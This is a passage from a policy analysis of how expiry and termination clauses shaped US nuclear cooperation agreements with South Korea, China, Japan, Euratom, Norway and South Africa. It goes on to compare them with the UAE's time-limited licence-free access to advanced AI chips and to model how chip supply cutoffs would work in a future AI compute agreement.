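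This explains why successive governments have defended a plant that produces plutonium Japan does not need. But the problem is a lack of storage, which Japan could solve with casks, as South Korea could, without separating any plutonium. The 2018 policy already calls for more storage, and Kansai Electric hopes to open an interim site around 2030. A government that wanted to end reprocessing would first need to find sites for the casks, and would probably have to offer Aomori something for keeping the spent fuel there until those sites were built.

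## When an approaching expiry gave bargaining power, and to whom

An approaching expiry gives bargaining power to whichever side would suffer less if the agreement ended. Which side that is depends on how much trade would stop, whether each side could find other partners, and which rules would apply if negotiations failed.

| | South Korea, 2014–2015 | China, 2015 | Japan, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
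| What the United States would have lost | Sales to Korean reactor projects, and a clear claim to its veto over used fuel | Work on four unfinished reactors, and the prospect of more | Nothing, because the agreement continued |
| What the partner would have lost | American parts for reactors at home and in the Emirates | American parts and support for the same four reactors | Nothing, for the same reason |
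| The partner's alternatives | Other sellers of fuel, but few substitutes for American parts | Its own designs, and Russian and French suppliers | European reprocessing plants, though American conditions applied there too |
| What changed in the text | Approval for early research steps, and a procedure for deciding on the rest | Consent to reprocess, pending procedures; stricter rules on inspection and military use | Nothing |
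| Who gained | Both, but the United States kept its veto | Both | Japan kept its consent; both sides gained a right to leave on six months' notice |

Three cases are too few to prove much, and these differ widely. South Korea and Japan are allies that rely on American protection, while China is a rival. The same administration negotiated the South Korean and Chinese texts at about the same time, so those two results are not independent. Nobody outside the governments knows what each side would have accepted under more pressure.

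None of the three agreements lapsed, so evidence about the effects of a lapse must come from other American nuclear agreements. Norway's lapsed in 2014 and South Africa's in 2022, and the United States and Euratom spent more than three months of 1996 without their main agreement.

### Whether a deadline strengthens the supplier

An approaching expiry should favor the supplier, because a buyer's reactors need fuel and parts for decades, while a supplier can usually sell to someone else. South Korea's experience only partly supports this. Seoul did drop its demand for advance consent, but only after the extension had eased the pressure of the March 2014 expiry.

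Euratom is a better example of an expiry that gave bargaining power. Clinton noted in his March 1995 *Message to the Congress on Nuclear Cooperation With EURATOM* that the 1978 law required an American right of consent to the reprocessing of exported fuel. The existing Euratom agreements did not include this right, but the law let presidents continue the trade by signing a waiver, which they did every year from 1980. The Europeans therefore had little reason to fear the yearly deadline. But the agreements were due to expire on December 31, 1995, and a waiver could not extend them.

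Talks between Euratom and the United States began in 1992 and were "lengthy and difficult," according to *Signature of Euratom/USA agreement for peaceful nuclear cooperation*, a notice from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. Negotiators finished a text in May 1995. In July the member governments asked the European Commission to reopen talks with Washington on unresolved points, according to Parltrack's *Euratom/USA agreement for peaceful nuclear cooperation*. They were evidently not desperate to sign, although the old agreement had fewer than six months left. The two sides signed on November 7, too late for Congress to complete its review by the end of the year. The new agreement took effect on April 12, 1996.

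The United States obtained the consent right it had wanted since 1978. The same agreement gave the Europeans long-term approval to continue reprocessing and allowed them to enrich uranium up to 20 percent. By then, Europe had its own enrichment and reprocessing plants and relied less and less on American fuel. The deadline helps explain why the Europeans finally accepted the principle of American consent, but they gave up little in practice, probably because they had alternatives.

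Taiwan accepted much stricter terms when it renewed its expiring agreement in 2014, promising to forgo all enrichment and reprocessing. This is the clearest case of a supplier getting what it wanted at a renewal. But few governments recognize Taiwan, and it depends on American arms, so its bargaining position would have been weak even without an approaching expiry.

### Threats that would also hurt the supplier

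A threat to let an agreement lapse works only if the other side believes it. If a lapse would hurt the United States more than signing the text on offer, the partner can expect it to sign eventually. The harm includes lost influence as well as lost sales. In 2015 the Obama administration argued that rejecting the Chinese agreement would leave the United States less able to affect China's nonproliferation behavior, according to the Arms Control Association.

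A deadline should strengthen the buyer when the supplier's own industry depends on the trade. China's renewal fits this claim. Westinghouse had unfinished reactors there, Congress attached no conditions, and China obtained advance consent to reprocess spent fuel. But China also accepted stricter rules on inspection and military use, and its existing reprocessing plants are a simpler explanation for the consent.

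South Korea counts against the claim. American companies were earning money from its project in the Emirates, and Kim and Hibbs noted that it made power plant equipment the United States could no longer produce, including critical parts for reactors under construction in America. South Korea still did not get its main demand, because a lapse would have hurt it too. When neither side can credibly threaten to let an agreement lapse, the existing rule tends to survive, and in this case that rule required South Korea to ask permission. Japan was in the opposite position in 2018 because its existing agreement already gave it what it wanted.

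Competition from other suppliers also weakens a supplier's threat to let an agreement lapse. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argued that this competition lets buyers play suppliers off against one another. American officials made a similar argument about China in 2015, saying they expected Russian and French companies to take any business Westinghouse lost.

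South Africa's 25-year agreement with the United States was due to end on December 4, 2022. That September, President Biden sent Congress a four-year extension that would have kept the 1995 text in force, according to the White House's *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (2022). South Africa only had to complete its domestic procedures before the two governments could sign, but they did not sign in time. The United States had been ready to extend the old terms, as it had with South Korea, so the missed deadline was hardly a case of a supplier carrying out a threat.

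The United States and South Africa had been discussing a full replacement for their agreement since 2018. Daily Maverick's *A new look into why the US blocked exports of nuclear fuel* (2023) cites unnamed officials who said Pretoria had refused a clause barring it from making its own fuel. South Africa had no immediate plans to do so but hoped to sell fuel to other African countries one day. American officials reportedly replied that restrictions on enrichment were standard. The United States does normally require partners to get its consent before enriching US-obligated material, but very few partners have promised not to enrich at all. The account comes from one side, and both governments were vague in public about why the agreement had lapsed.

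The lapse first affected an American company, Westinghouse, which sent components to Sweden to be assembled into fuel for Koeberg, South Africa's only nuclear power station. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2023) suspended the license for those exports. Eskom, the state utility that owns Koeberg, had always kept Framatome of France as a second supplier, and it told Daily Maverick that it had arranged enough fuel for three years. In July 2023 South Africa's state nuclear company signed a memorandum with TVEL, a Russian supplier, on making fuel.

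By January 2024 the talks were deadlocked, according to the South African Institute of International Affairs' *The Future of SA Nuclear Energy Post-123 Agreement* (2024). The institute found that the lapse had not significantly affected the latest refueling but might cause difficulties later. South Africa was still missing from the list of agreements that Kerr and Nikitin published in September 2026, and the proposed extension would also have expired by now. The United States has not obtained the clause it wanted, and American exporters still cannot supply a power station licensed to run until 2044 and 2045.

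A lapse can also do so little harm that it gives neither side bargaining power. Norway's agreement ended in July 2014, and nobody hurried to replace it. In the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' hearing record, *Reviewing the Civil Nuclear Agreement with Norway* (2017), Countryman called a replacement a low priority. The agreement had mainly covered research at Norway's Halden reactor, where American companies and laboratories tested fuel and materials. He knew of no transfers during the first two years of the lapse. The United States could also have made small shipments under a separate supply agreement with the IAEA.

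Negotiations began after American companies asked for a legal basis to export again. One supplier wanted to send test material in early 2017, and the planned transfers for the following year totaled less than two kilograms. Congress passed a special law in December 2016 because the normal review might not have finished before the session ended. The new agreement took effect in January 2017, two and a half years after the old one expired.

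Unlike the old text, the new one requires American consent before Norway enriches US-obligated material. This is poor evidence of American bargaining power, because Norway had no enrichment plant and no known plan to build one. Norway also kept its advance consent to send spent fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing, over Markey's objections.

Congress has since made it harder for American negotiators to threaten a lapse, because foreign governments can now see from the 2025 law on expiring agreements that the United States would normally prefer to renew.

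### What buyers do when they expect a squeeze

Economists call a related danger the hold-up problem. A buyer who invests in a project that depends on one supplier loses bargaining power once the money is spent. Suppose a power station costs $8 billion to build and will earn $10 billion after fuel and running costs, half of it before the supply agreement comes up for renewal. At renewal, the supplier demands $3 billion. The buyer agrees because the remaining $5 billion of earnings depends on the supply. This reduces its total earnings to $7 billion, $1 billion less than the station cost to build.

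A buyer who foresees this will not build the plant, and the supplier will lose the sale. If the buyer could switch to another supplier at renewal for $1 billion, the first supplier could not charge more than that to renew. The buyer would then keep at least $9 billion, and the plant would be worth building. A long agreement can give similar protection. In a nuclear agreement, the supplier is more likely to demand a stricter rule than a sum of money, but a utility that has already built a reprocessing plant has the same reason to worry.

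There is good evidence of this behavior in other energy markets. In a 1987 study of American coal contracts, the economist Paul Joskow found that power stations and mines signed longer contracts when they depended more on each other. A station built beside a mine, for example, cannot easily switch to another supplier.

South Africa had reason to fear long before 2022 that the United States would withhold nuclear fuel. According to *The Politics of Nuclear Energy in Africa*, the United States agreed in 1973 to supply enriched fuel for the Koeberg plant, and in 1975 extended the commitment until 25 years after the plant's start-up. The United States then cut off fuel for a South African research reactor in protest at the country's enrichment plant and weapons program. After Congress tightened the law in 1978, the United States withheld the Koeberg fuel too.

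According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in South Africa*, South Africa then built its own plants under sanctions to convert and enrich uranium and to make fuel for Koeberg. The enrichment plant was uneconomic and closed in 1995. The country now buys these services abroad, including nearly half of its enrichment from Russia.

Fear of losing supply was only part of the reason South Africa enriched uranium. It began building its first enrichment plant in 1971, before the United States stopped any deliveries, and used the output in nuclear weapons. The sanctions also punished apartheid. Still, the Koeberg plants show how a cutoff can encourage the technology that the supplier wants to restrict. This is expensive for both sides and worse for nonproliferation than an ordinary loss of sales.

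Of the three main cases, Japan fits the theory best. It wanted predictable US consent before its utilities spent heavily on reprocessing, and it obtained a 30-year guarantee. But the guarantee protected investment in the Rokkasho reprocessing plant even after the breeder reactors that justified it had failed. A long commitment can therefore also encourage a buyer to keep building something it no longer needs.

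South Korea is a poor example of a buyer that mainly feared being pressured at renewal, because it asked for a shorter agreement, and such a buyer would have wanted the longest term available. China reduced its exposure to that pressure by moving production of the AP1000 reactor to Chinese companies, but it had wanted its own reactor industry anyway.

### What automatic extension gives up

The American agreements with Japan (2018), Morocco (2021), Turkey (2023) and Euratom (April 2026) continued automatically when a term ended. Kerr and Nikitin list no newer text for any of them. The agreements with South Korea, China, Taiwan and Norway had no automatic extension, and each of these partners accepted new terms. On this evidence, a government that agrees to automatic extension gives up an occasion to change the rules.

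Trust might explain part of the pattern. Negotiators may grant automatic extension mainly to partners with whom they expect no disputes, which leaves less to renegotiate when the term ends. This is plausible for Japan and Euratom but less convincing for Turkey, whose agreement took almost eight years to enter into force, partly because American officials had learned of Turkish companies' links to nuclear smuggling.

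The loss also depends on whether the supplier wanted anything. In 2018 the Trump administration did not want to renegotiate with Japan, so it gave up an opportunity it had no plan to use. A different administration might have gained a good deal, because Japan's recycling program depended on American consent. If that consent had been due to end with the agreement, Tokyo would have had much more at risk than Washington. A real expiry would probably have helped the United States more in this renewal than in the other two. It would also have given Japan's utilities a reason to invest less in reprocessing as 2018 approached, which many American critics would have welcomed.

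Automatic extension would have kept the Norwegian and South African agreements in force while the two sides talked. Norway's agreement lapsed through lack of interest, and South Africa's lapsed while the paperwork for an agreed extension was unfinished. Neither lapse won the United States a valuable concession.

The Euratom agreement is a compromise between a fixed term and an open-ended one. According to CORDIS, either side can end it only at the close of the first 30 years or of a later five-year period, with six months' notice, except in cases of serious violation. The first opportunity required notice by October 2025. Kerr and Nikitin still counted the agreement as active in September 2026, so neither side had used that opportunity. The next is in April 2031. A government that wants changes can therefore prepare for a known date, and utilities are protected from sudden termination between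 those dates.

The date when an extension is due is useful only if officials treat it as a time to decide whether to extend the agreement. The U.S. Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* already lists 2040 as the end of South Korea's agreement, although either government can still block the five-year extension that begins in 2035.

### A right to terminate at any time

A party that can leave at any time should be able to make demands without waiting for an expiry. Japan's case offers some support for this. Its foreign minister called the agreement unstable as the end of the guaranteed term approached, and its government promised to reduce its plutonium in the same month that the right to leave took effect. But the United States was also negotiating with North Korea and had its own reasons to press Japan. The right to leave may have helped bring about the promise,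 but it has not led to a large reduction in Japan's plutonium.

The agreement with China is evidence against the idea that a right to terminate gives bargaining power. Since 2015, the United States could have ended the agreement at any time with a year's notice. It did not do so during an indictment, a trade war or a rapid expansion of China's arsenal, and used export licenses instead. A license suspension can target one company or product, takes effect at once and is easy to reverse. Termination would also end sales that Washington still wants, which would hurt the United States so much that China has little reason to believe the threat.

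South Korea has the same right but has not used it to press for enrichment. It needs American parts and protection, so a threat to leave would be even less believable from South Korea than from the United States.

A narrower right can be more useful. The 2016 agreement with Norway lets the United States revoke its advance consent to reprocessing and leave the rest of the agreement in force. It can do so only in exceptional circumstances, for example if continuing the consent would significantly increase the risk of proliferation. Revoking consent would cost American exporters little, but a government that merely wanted better terms could not easily claim an exceptional danger.

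### Explanations that have little to do with dates

A partner's existing technology predicts the outcomes better than the timing of its renewal does. Kim and Hibbs wrote that the United States accepts enrichment and reprocessing mainly in nuclear-weapon states and in countries that already had plants and good nonproliferation records. Japan, China and Euratom had reprocessing plants and received long-term consent. South Korea and Taiwan had no such plants and did not receive it. South Africa had closed its enrichment plants decades before the dispute over fuel production. If this rule decided the results, Washington would have refused South Korea long-term consent in 2015 regardless of when the existing agreement expired.

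Russia and Saudi Arabia are exceptions to the rule. Russia has reprocessing plants but no advance consent, while the 2026 Saudi agreement offers a possible route to enrichment even though Saudi Arabia has never had an enrichment plant. Both cases suggest that political relations can matter more than a country's technical history.

Bargaining over other matters can also give a country more power than an approaching expiry. South Korea won its most favorable statement on enrichment in November 2025, a decade before its agreement was due to expire, as part of a deal on tariffs and investment. In October 2026, World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) reported a $120 billion framework for eight new reactors in the United States, two of them of South Korean design. An American official called Korean companies' participation in the wider nuclear expansion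 "almost mandatory." Their role should give Seoul more influence than the agreement's expiry date does, but the enrichment talks were still stalled in November 2026.

Argentina's agreement will soon provide another test of whether an approaching expiry gives bargaining power. It ends on October 16, 2027, and can continue only if both governments agree. If the review took as long as South Korea's did in 2015, a text would have to reach Congress by early May 2027. Argentina has its own enrichment technology and has not signed the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which Washington has long encouraged its partners to accept. If Argentina signs the protocol to secure a renewal, that would be better evidence of a deadline's effect than any of the three East Asian cases.

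## Time limits in US agreements on AI chips

Since July 2026, G42, a state-backed technology company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and its subsidiary Core42 have been able to buy advanced American AI chips in any quantity without an export license. This permission is due to expire on April 6, 2027, the only firm end date that the US or the UAE has made public for the UAE's access to chips. The date is set in a note in the US export regulations, not in the agreement the two governments announced in 2025. The Commerce Department can change it without asking Congress or the UAE.

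### The announcements of May 2025

In May 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for a 5-gigawatt AI campus. A consortium led by G42 would build it, starting with 1 gigawatt, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the project builds on the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a new framework between the two governments.

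Days earlier, the Commerce Department had announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January. That rule sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many chips the middle tier, including the Gulf states, could buy. Under it, a foreign company that met strict security standards could have bought the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia H100 chips by 2027, according to *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025).

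The two governments did not publish the text of their framework. Press reports described a plan for the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* still used the yearly figure in September 2026. G42 had sought about 100,000 chips a year for itself, and most of the rest would go to American companies with data centers in the country. The 2027 date in these reports applied to the chip purchases and did not set an expiry date for the partnership.

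In return, the White House said, the UAE would build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, but Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that such totals often include projects already under way.

Saudi Arabia made a similar deal. In its reported first phase, the state-backed company Humain would buy 18,000 Nvidia chips. Humain later advertised a plan for 600,000 over three years.

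### The licenses of November 2025

Each sale still needed a license after the announcements, and the first large approvals took six months. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a gigawatt of computing needs roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, 35,000 chips would provide about 70 megawatts of computing, and the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus would need about 14 licenses of that size.

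US export licenses normally last four years, but the department has not published the dates on these two or their "rigorous security and reporting requirements." The Middle East Institute urged it to publish the requirements, partly so that other countries would know what to prepare for.

In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture," a monitoring system meant to let American officials confirm that nobody is using G42's chips in breach of US export rules. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it as a pilot that tracks every workload cryptographically. Helberg called it voluntary, so G42 may be free to stop.

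A month later, after officials from both countries met to discuss export controls, the State Department reaffirmed "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance," according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The compliance condition gives Washington a reason to stop sales at any time but sets no date on which it must decide whether to continue them.

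| Subject | Public | Reported or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain in November 2025 | Up to 500,000 a year for the UAE |
| Duration | G42's and Core42's license-free access ends on April 6, 2027 | Purchasing plan until at least 2027; dates on the 2025 licenses |
| Investment | $1.4 trillion pledge; matching data centers in the United States | How far licenses depended on particular investments |
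| Security | General promises and a voluntary monitoring system | The requirements in the licenses |

### A draft that priced access by quantity

In March 2026 American officials were considering a general system for chip exports. Alper and Nellis, reporting for Reuters, described a draft under which the conditions would become stricter as the quantity rose:

- For fewer than 1,000 chips, a buyer could avoid the license requirement if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped anyone linking them into a larger cluster.
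- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances, as Saudi Arabia already had.
- For up to 200,000 chips, American export control officials might also visit the site.
- For 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's country might have to invest in American AI data centers or give security guarantees.

The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules and said it wanted to formalize the approach of its Gulf agreements. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help prevent smuggling to China. But he objected that it applied worldwide, which suggested to him that the administration cared more about bargaining power over allies than about security.

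The department appears to have dropped these tiers. Its July 2026 rule for the UAE set no quantity limits, and its next general rule, in November, did not adopt the tiers either. The draft would have given Washington a chance to bargain whenever a country wanted a larger installation, even if no agreement was about to expire.

### The rule of July 10, 2026

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the rule that eased export controls on the UAE. It left most license requirements in place but let more exports qualify for exceptions to them. The Commerce Department moved the country into Country Group A:5, a favored category that includes South Korea and many European countries. It did not treat the UAE quite like the others, though. It kept the license requirement for advanced chips and exempted only the buyers on a new list:

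- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42 and Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Every final user of the chips must be on the list, so G42 could not avoid the April deadline by having a ministry buy chips for it. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the secretary of commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which can normally review export license applications, have no stated role.

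The department justified the change by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also cited Emirati investment in the United States, which it valued at more than $1 trillion. It credited the UAE with effective export controls and noted that an American export control officer works in the country.

That last point is open to question. A source told Reuters in early 2025 that smugglers had moved AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE (*UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*). The Emirati authorities may have improved their controls since, but the department published no evidence that would let outsiders judge.

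### The dispute over what Washington received

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy criticized the decision in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), saying it was unclear what the United States had gained. The UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments and had offered no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The rule also removed the limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centers, because those limits had been conditions of licenses that no longer applied.

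The United States may get something in return for giving the UAE license-free access to AI chips. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become an American company, mostly owned by American investors, which would give Washington more oversight. The administration might also have wanted to reward a partner in the war. These are substantial benefits if they last, but the UAE received the access before G42 had changed its ownership.

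The paper's claim that Emirati companies could now buy millions of chips probably overstates what G42 could do with its new freedom. The rule sets no ceiling, but G42's approval lasts only 270 days. Even at 500,000 chips a year, the rate reported for the whole country, G42 would get about 370,000 in that time. The paper also notes that the war had slowed construction and raised its cost, and that only a first batch of chips had reached G42 before the rule.

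Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some commentary on the rule "inaccurate." He argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

Democrats in Congress have also raised the question of private interests. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, G42's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser, bought 49 percent of a Trump family cryptocurrency venture shortly before Trump returned to office. Helberg denied a connection, saying the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway. According to TNW, there has been no finding of improper conduct.

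### Which reviews ended and which remain

| Subject | Before July 10, 2026 | Under the July rule |
|---|---|---|
| G42 and Core42 | License needed, with a maximum quantity | No license or maximum until April 6, 2027 |
| UAE government and the eight American companies | License needed | No license and no end date |
| Other companies in the UAE | License needed | License needed, unless the company joins the list |
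| Security and reporting | Conditions attached to licenses | No conditions in the approval itself |
| Dangerous uses and users | Separate license requirements | The same requirements still apply |

Most importantly, US officials lost a regular occasion for review. Under the old system, G42 needed a new license to buy more chips than it already had permission for. Officials could use each application to ask about security, and they reportedly used the first one to press the UAE on its investment pledges. Now they have to start a review themselves, except for G42 and Core42, whose approval expires.

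The Commerce Department can still remove a company from the list, put it on the Entity List or move the whole country back to a less favored group. Some private commitments also remain. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, it got the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

The July rule didn't help Humain, because chip sales to Saudi Arabia still need licenses. Leber and his coauthors expected the Saudis and others to ask for the terms the UAE got. South Korea made a similar comparison when it saw the Saudi nuclear agreement.

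In November the department restored one of the controls whose absence the critics had objected to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply chips to any data center in the world that will give companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, access to a significant amount of computing power. The July approvals do not override this kind of restriction, so the rule covers G42 too.

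Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 H100 chips. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license, and the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. Washington closed most of the gap in four months without negotiating a new agreement, though the UAE may still be useful to Chinese companies for renting smaller amounts of computing power.

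### G42's deadline in April 2027

In its explanation of the July rule, the department said that G42 and Core42 will have to apply again to stay on the list if they have not become "U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. The rule does not define a US company. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) takes it to mean one with its headquarters in the United States. TNW, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that G42's options included bringing in an American majority shareholder or setting up a new company in the United States. G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake but had made no final decision.

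In this case, an approaching expiry seems to give the supplier real bargaining power. G42 has few good alternatives because it removed Huawei's equipment to win Microsoft's investment. A lapse would also harm the United States much less than the end of a nuclear agreement would, because the eight American companies could still buy chips for their data centers in the UAE. Nvidia would sell fewer chips to G42 but keep what may be the larger part of the market.

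There are two reasons for caution. The Emiratis had reportedly already promised American ownership, so the deadline may only be enforcing that promise. The UAE can also put pressure on Washington by slowing its investments, and it is a military partner in a region at war.

The deadline is also easy to move. The department can extend the approval by giving notice, or approve a new application under the 30-day procedure. To avoid a gap, G42 would have to apply by early March. If the department routinely renews the approval, the deadline will have little more effect than one that extends automatically.

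TNW argues that American ownership appeals to G42 because every other arrangement would have to be renewed. An American owner would probably free G42 from the April deadline, but the department could still amend G42's entry, as it can those of Microsoft and Amazon, which are on the same list.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, a wider agreement on AI technology, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Saudi Arabia did not sign. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, which the United States began in December 2025 to strengthen the supply chains for chips, minerals and energy.

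The signatories set out a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure need protection, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). They also proposed five working groups, on policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. No expiry date has been reported, and one would matter little, because the declaration does not allocate chips that a country could lose. The working groups could still become a forum for negotiating common security conditions, much as the High-Level Bilateral Commission gave South Korea a regular forum for its nuclear requests.

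### Why Washington can change chip terms so easily

The Atomic Energy Act forbids major nuclear exports to a country that has no 123 agreement. No comparable law applies to AI chips. The Commerce Department controls their export under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which does not require an agreement with the buyer's country, a fixed term or a review by Congress. The department can therefore permit or refuse sales whether or not an agreement exists.

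It can also act quickly, because the 2018 act exempts export rules from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment. The July rule took effect the day the department released it, and the November rule took effect on publication, with 60 days for comments afterward. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the November rule, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release.

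The government has sometimes changed the terms without changing the regulations. The department announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but did not repeal it until 18 months later, in November 2026. Until then, the regulations still required a license for advanced chips worldwide, and exporters to most countries relied on official guidance that they could ignore the requirement.

This makes a promised term much less secure for the buyer than the term of a nuclear agreement. If the United States promised a country chips until 2032, a later administration could restrict them by regulation at any time. The buyer could complain of a broken promise, but the promise alone would not authorize an export. Nuclear buyers face some of the same risk, since each export needs a license as well as an agreement. But they have a published text with notice periods and rules about what happens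 when cooperation ends.

The United States can reconsider its chip exports at any time, but an expiry date is still useful because the approval then ends if officials do nothing. G42's approval will end in April unless the department decides to continue it, whereas removing G42 from the list would mean publicly withdrawing a privilege from a wartime partner.

Congress will have no formal vote on that decision. Once Democrats take control of both chambers in January, they can hold hearings and demand the unpublished terms. They would have to pass a law, which Trump could veto, to impose a fixed term or a right of review on future chip exports.

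## What nuclear term clauses would do in an AI compute agreement

Instead of relying on a rule like the one for G42, the United States and a partner country could negotiate an AI compute agreement with a published text that sets how many chips the partner could buy, on what conditions and for how long. The drafters could borrow term clauses from nuclear agreements, but several of those clauses would work differently for chips, because newer chips outclass them within a few years.

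Proposals for chip agreements seem to cover inspection more than end dates. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of the most powerful AI systems. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026) suggests tying the UAE's yearly chip imports to its cooperation against diversion, and describes interest in Abu Dhabi in extending the arrangement to 2030. One has to infer the likely effects of most other clauses from the nuclear cases.

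### A fixed term

A fixed term would stop new deliveries on a known date and leave the buyer with the chips it already had. The Biden administration's abandoned Diffusion Rule came close to this. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), most middle-tier countries could each have imported up to the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips between 2025 and 2027. That limit could have doubled for a government that signed an agreement with the United States.

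The pressure on a buyer at expiry depends on how quickly chips improve. Suppose a country receives the same number of chips every year for five years, each year's chips are 1.4 times as fast as the last, and every chip lasts five years. If the first delivery provides 1 unit of computing power, the next four provide 1.4, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 units, for a total of 10.9.

Then supply stops. A year later the country has retired its first chips and has 9.9 units left. Renewal would have added a delivery of 5.4, for a total of 15.3, so the country has 65 percent of the computing power it would have had with renewal. The figure falls to 40 percent after two years and 22 percent after three. In general, if chips improve by a factor of g each year and last L years, the share after n years is (g^(L−n) − 1) / (g^L − 1).

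Measured rates of improvement are close to the one in the illustration. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, reported a trend equivalent to about 1.35 times a year. Epoch AI, the research institute where Rahman works, estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. But many buyers also increase their spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the total computing power of chips sold grows 2.5 times a year, so a country that wanted to keep its share of the market would have to increase the computing power it buys at the same rate.

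Service life is harder to estimate. Amazon writes off its servers over five years, while Google and Microsoft use six, according to theCUBE Research. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) argues that the hardware loses its economic value in about three years. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives one to three years, based partly on an unnamed Google architect's statement that heat and electrical stress wear out busy chips within three years.

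Field data cast doubt on the architect's claim. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, almost 98 percent would last five years. Operators probably retire most chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, and a buyer that cannot get newer chips would not have that reason to retire its old ones.

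The table shows the computing power of a country whose supply has stopped, as a percentage of what it would have had after renewing.

| Assumptions | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: equal deliveries, improvement of 1.4 times a year, five-year life | 65 | 40 | 22 |
| Equal deliveries, Rahman's rate of 1.35, five-year life | 67 | 42 | 24 |
| Equal spending, Epoch AI's price trend of 1.49, five-year life | 62 | 36 | 19 |
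| Equal spending, 1.49, six-year life | 64 | 40 | 23 |
| Equal spending, 1.49, three-year life | 53 | 21 | 0 |
| Equal spending, 1.49, and the country keeps every old chip running after supply stops | 67 | 45 | 30 |
| Purchases growing 2.5 times a year, five-year life | 39 | 15 | 5 |

The exact rate of chip improvement makes little difference. How long the chips last matters more, and whether the country would otherwise have kept buying more matters most. Comparing chips by raw speed may also understate the gap for some uses. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, which suggests that newer chips are especially good at running agents.

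All these percentages are relative, though. The country in the illustration still has 60 percent of its original computing power three years after the last delivery, and it loses almost none if it keeps the old chips running. Expiry would hurt a government that wanted to train leading AI models much more than one that wanted to run software for hospitals.

A reactor differs on both counts. It can produce as much electricity in its thirtieth year as in its first, and better reactors elsewhere do not make that electricity less useful. It needs fresh fuel every year or two, but its owner may be able to buy that from another country, as South Africa could from France when its American agreement lapsed. Chips need no fuel, but a buyer that wants to keep up needs the next generation of chips, and few suppliers outside American control can offer a substitute.

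### Early consultation and extensions

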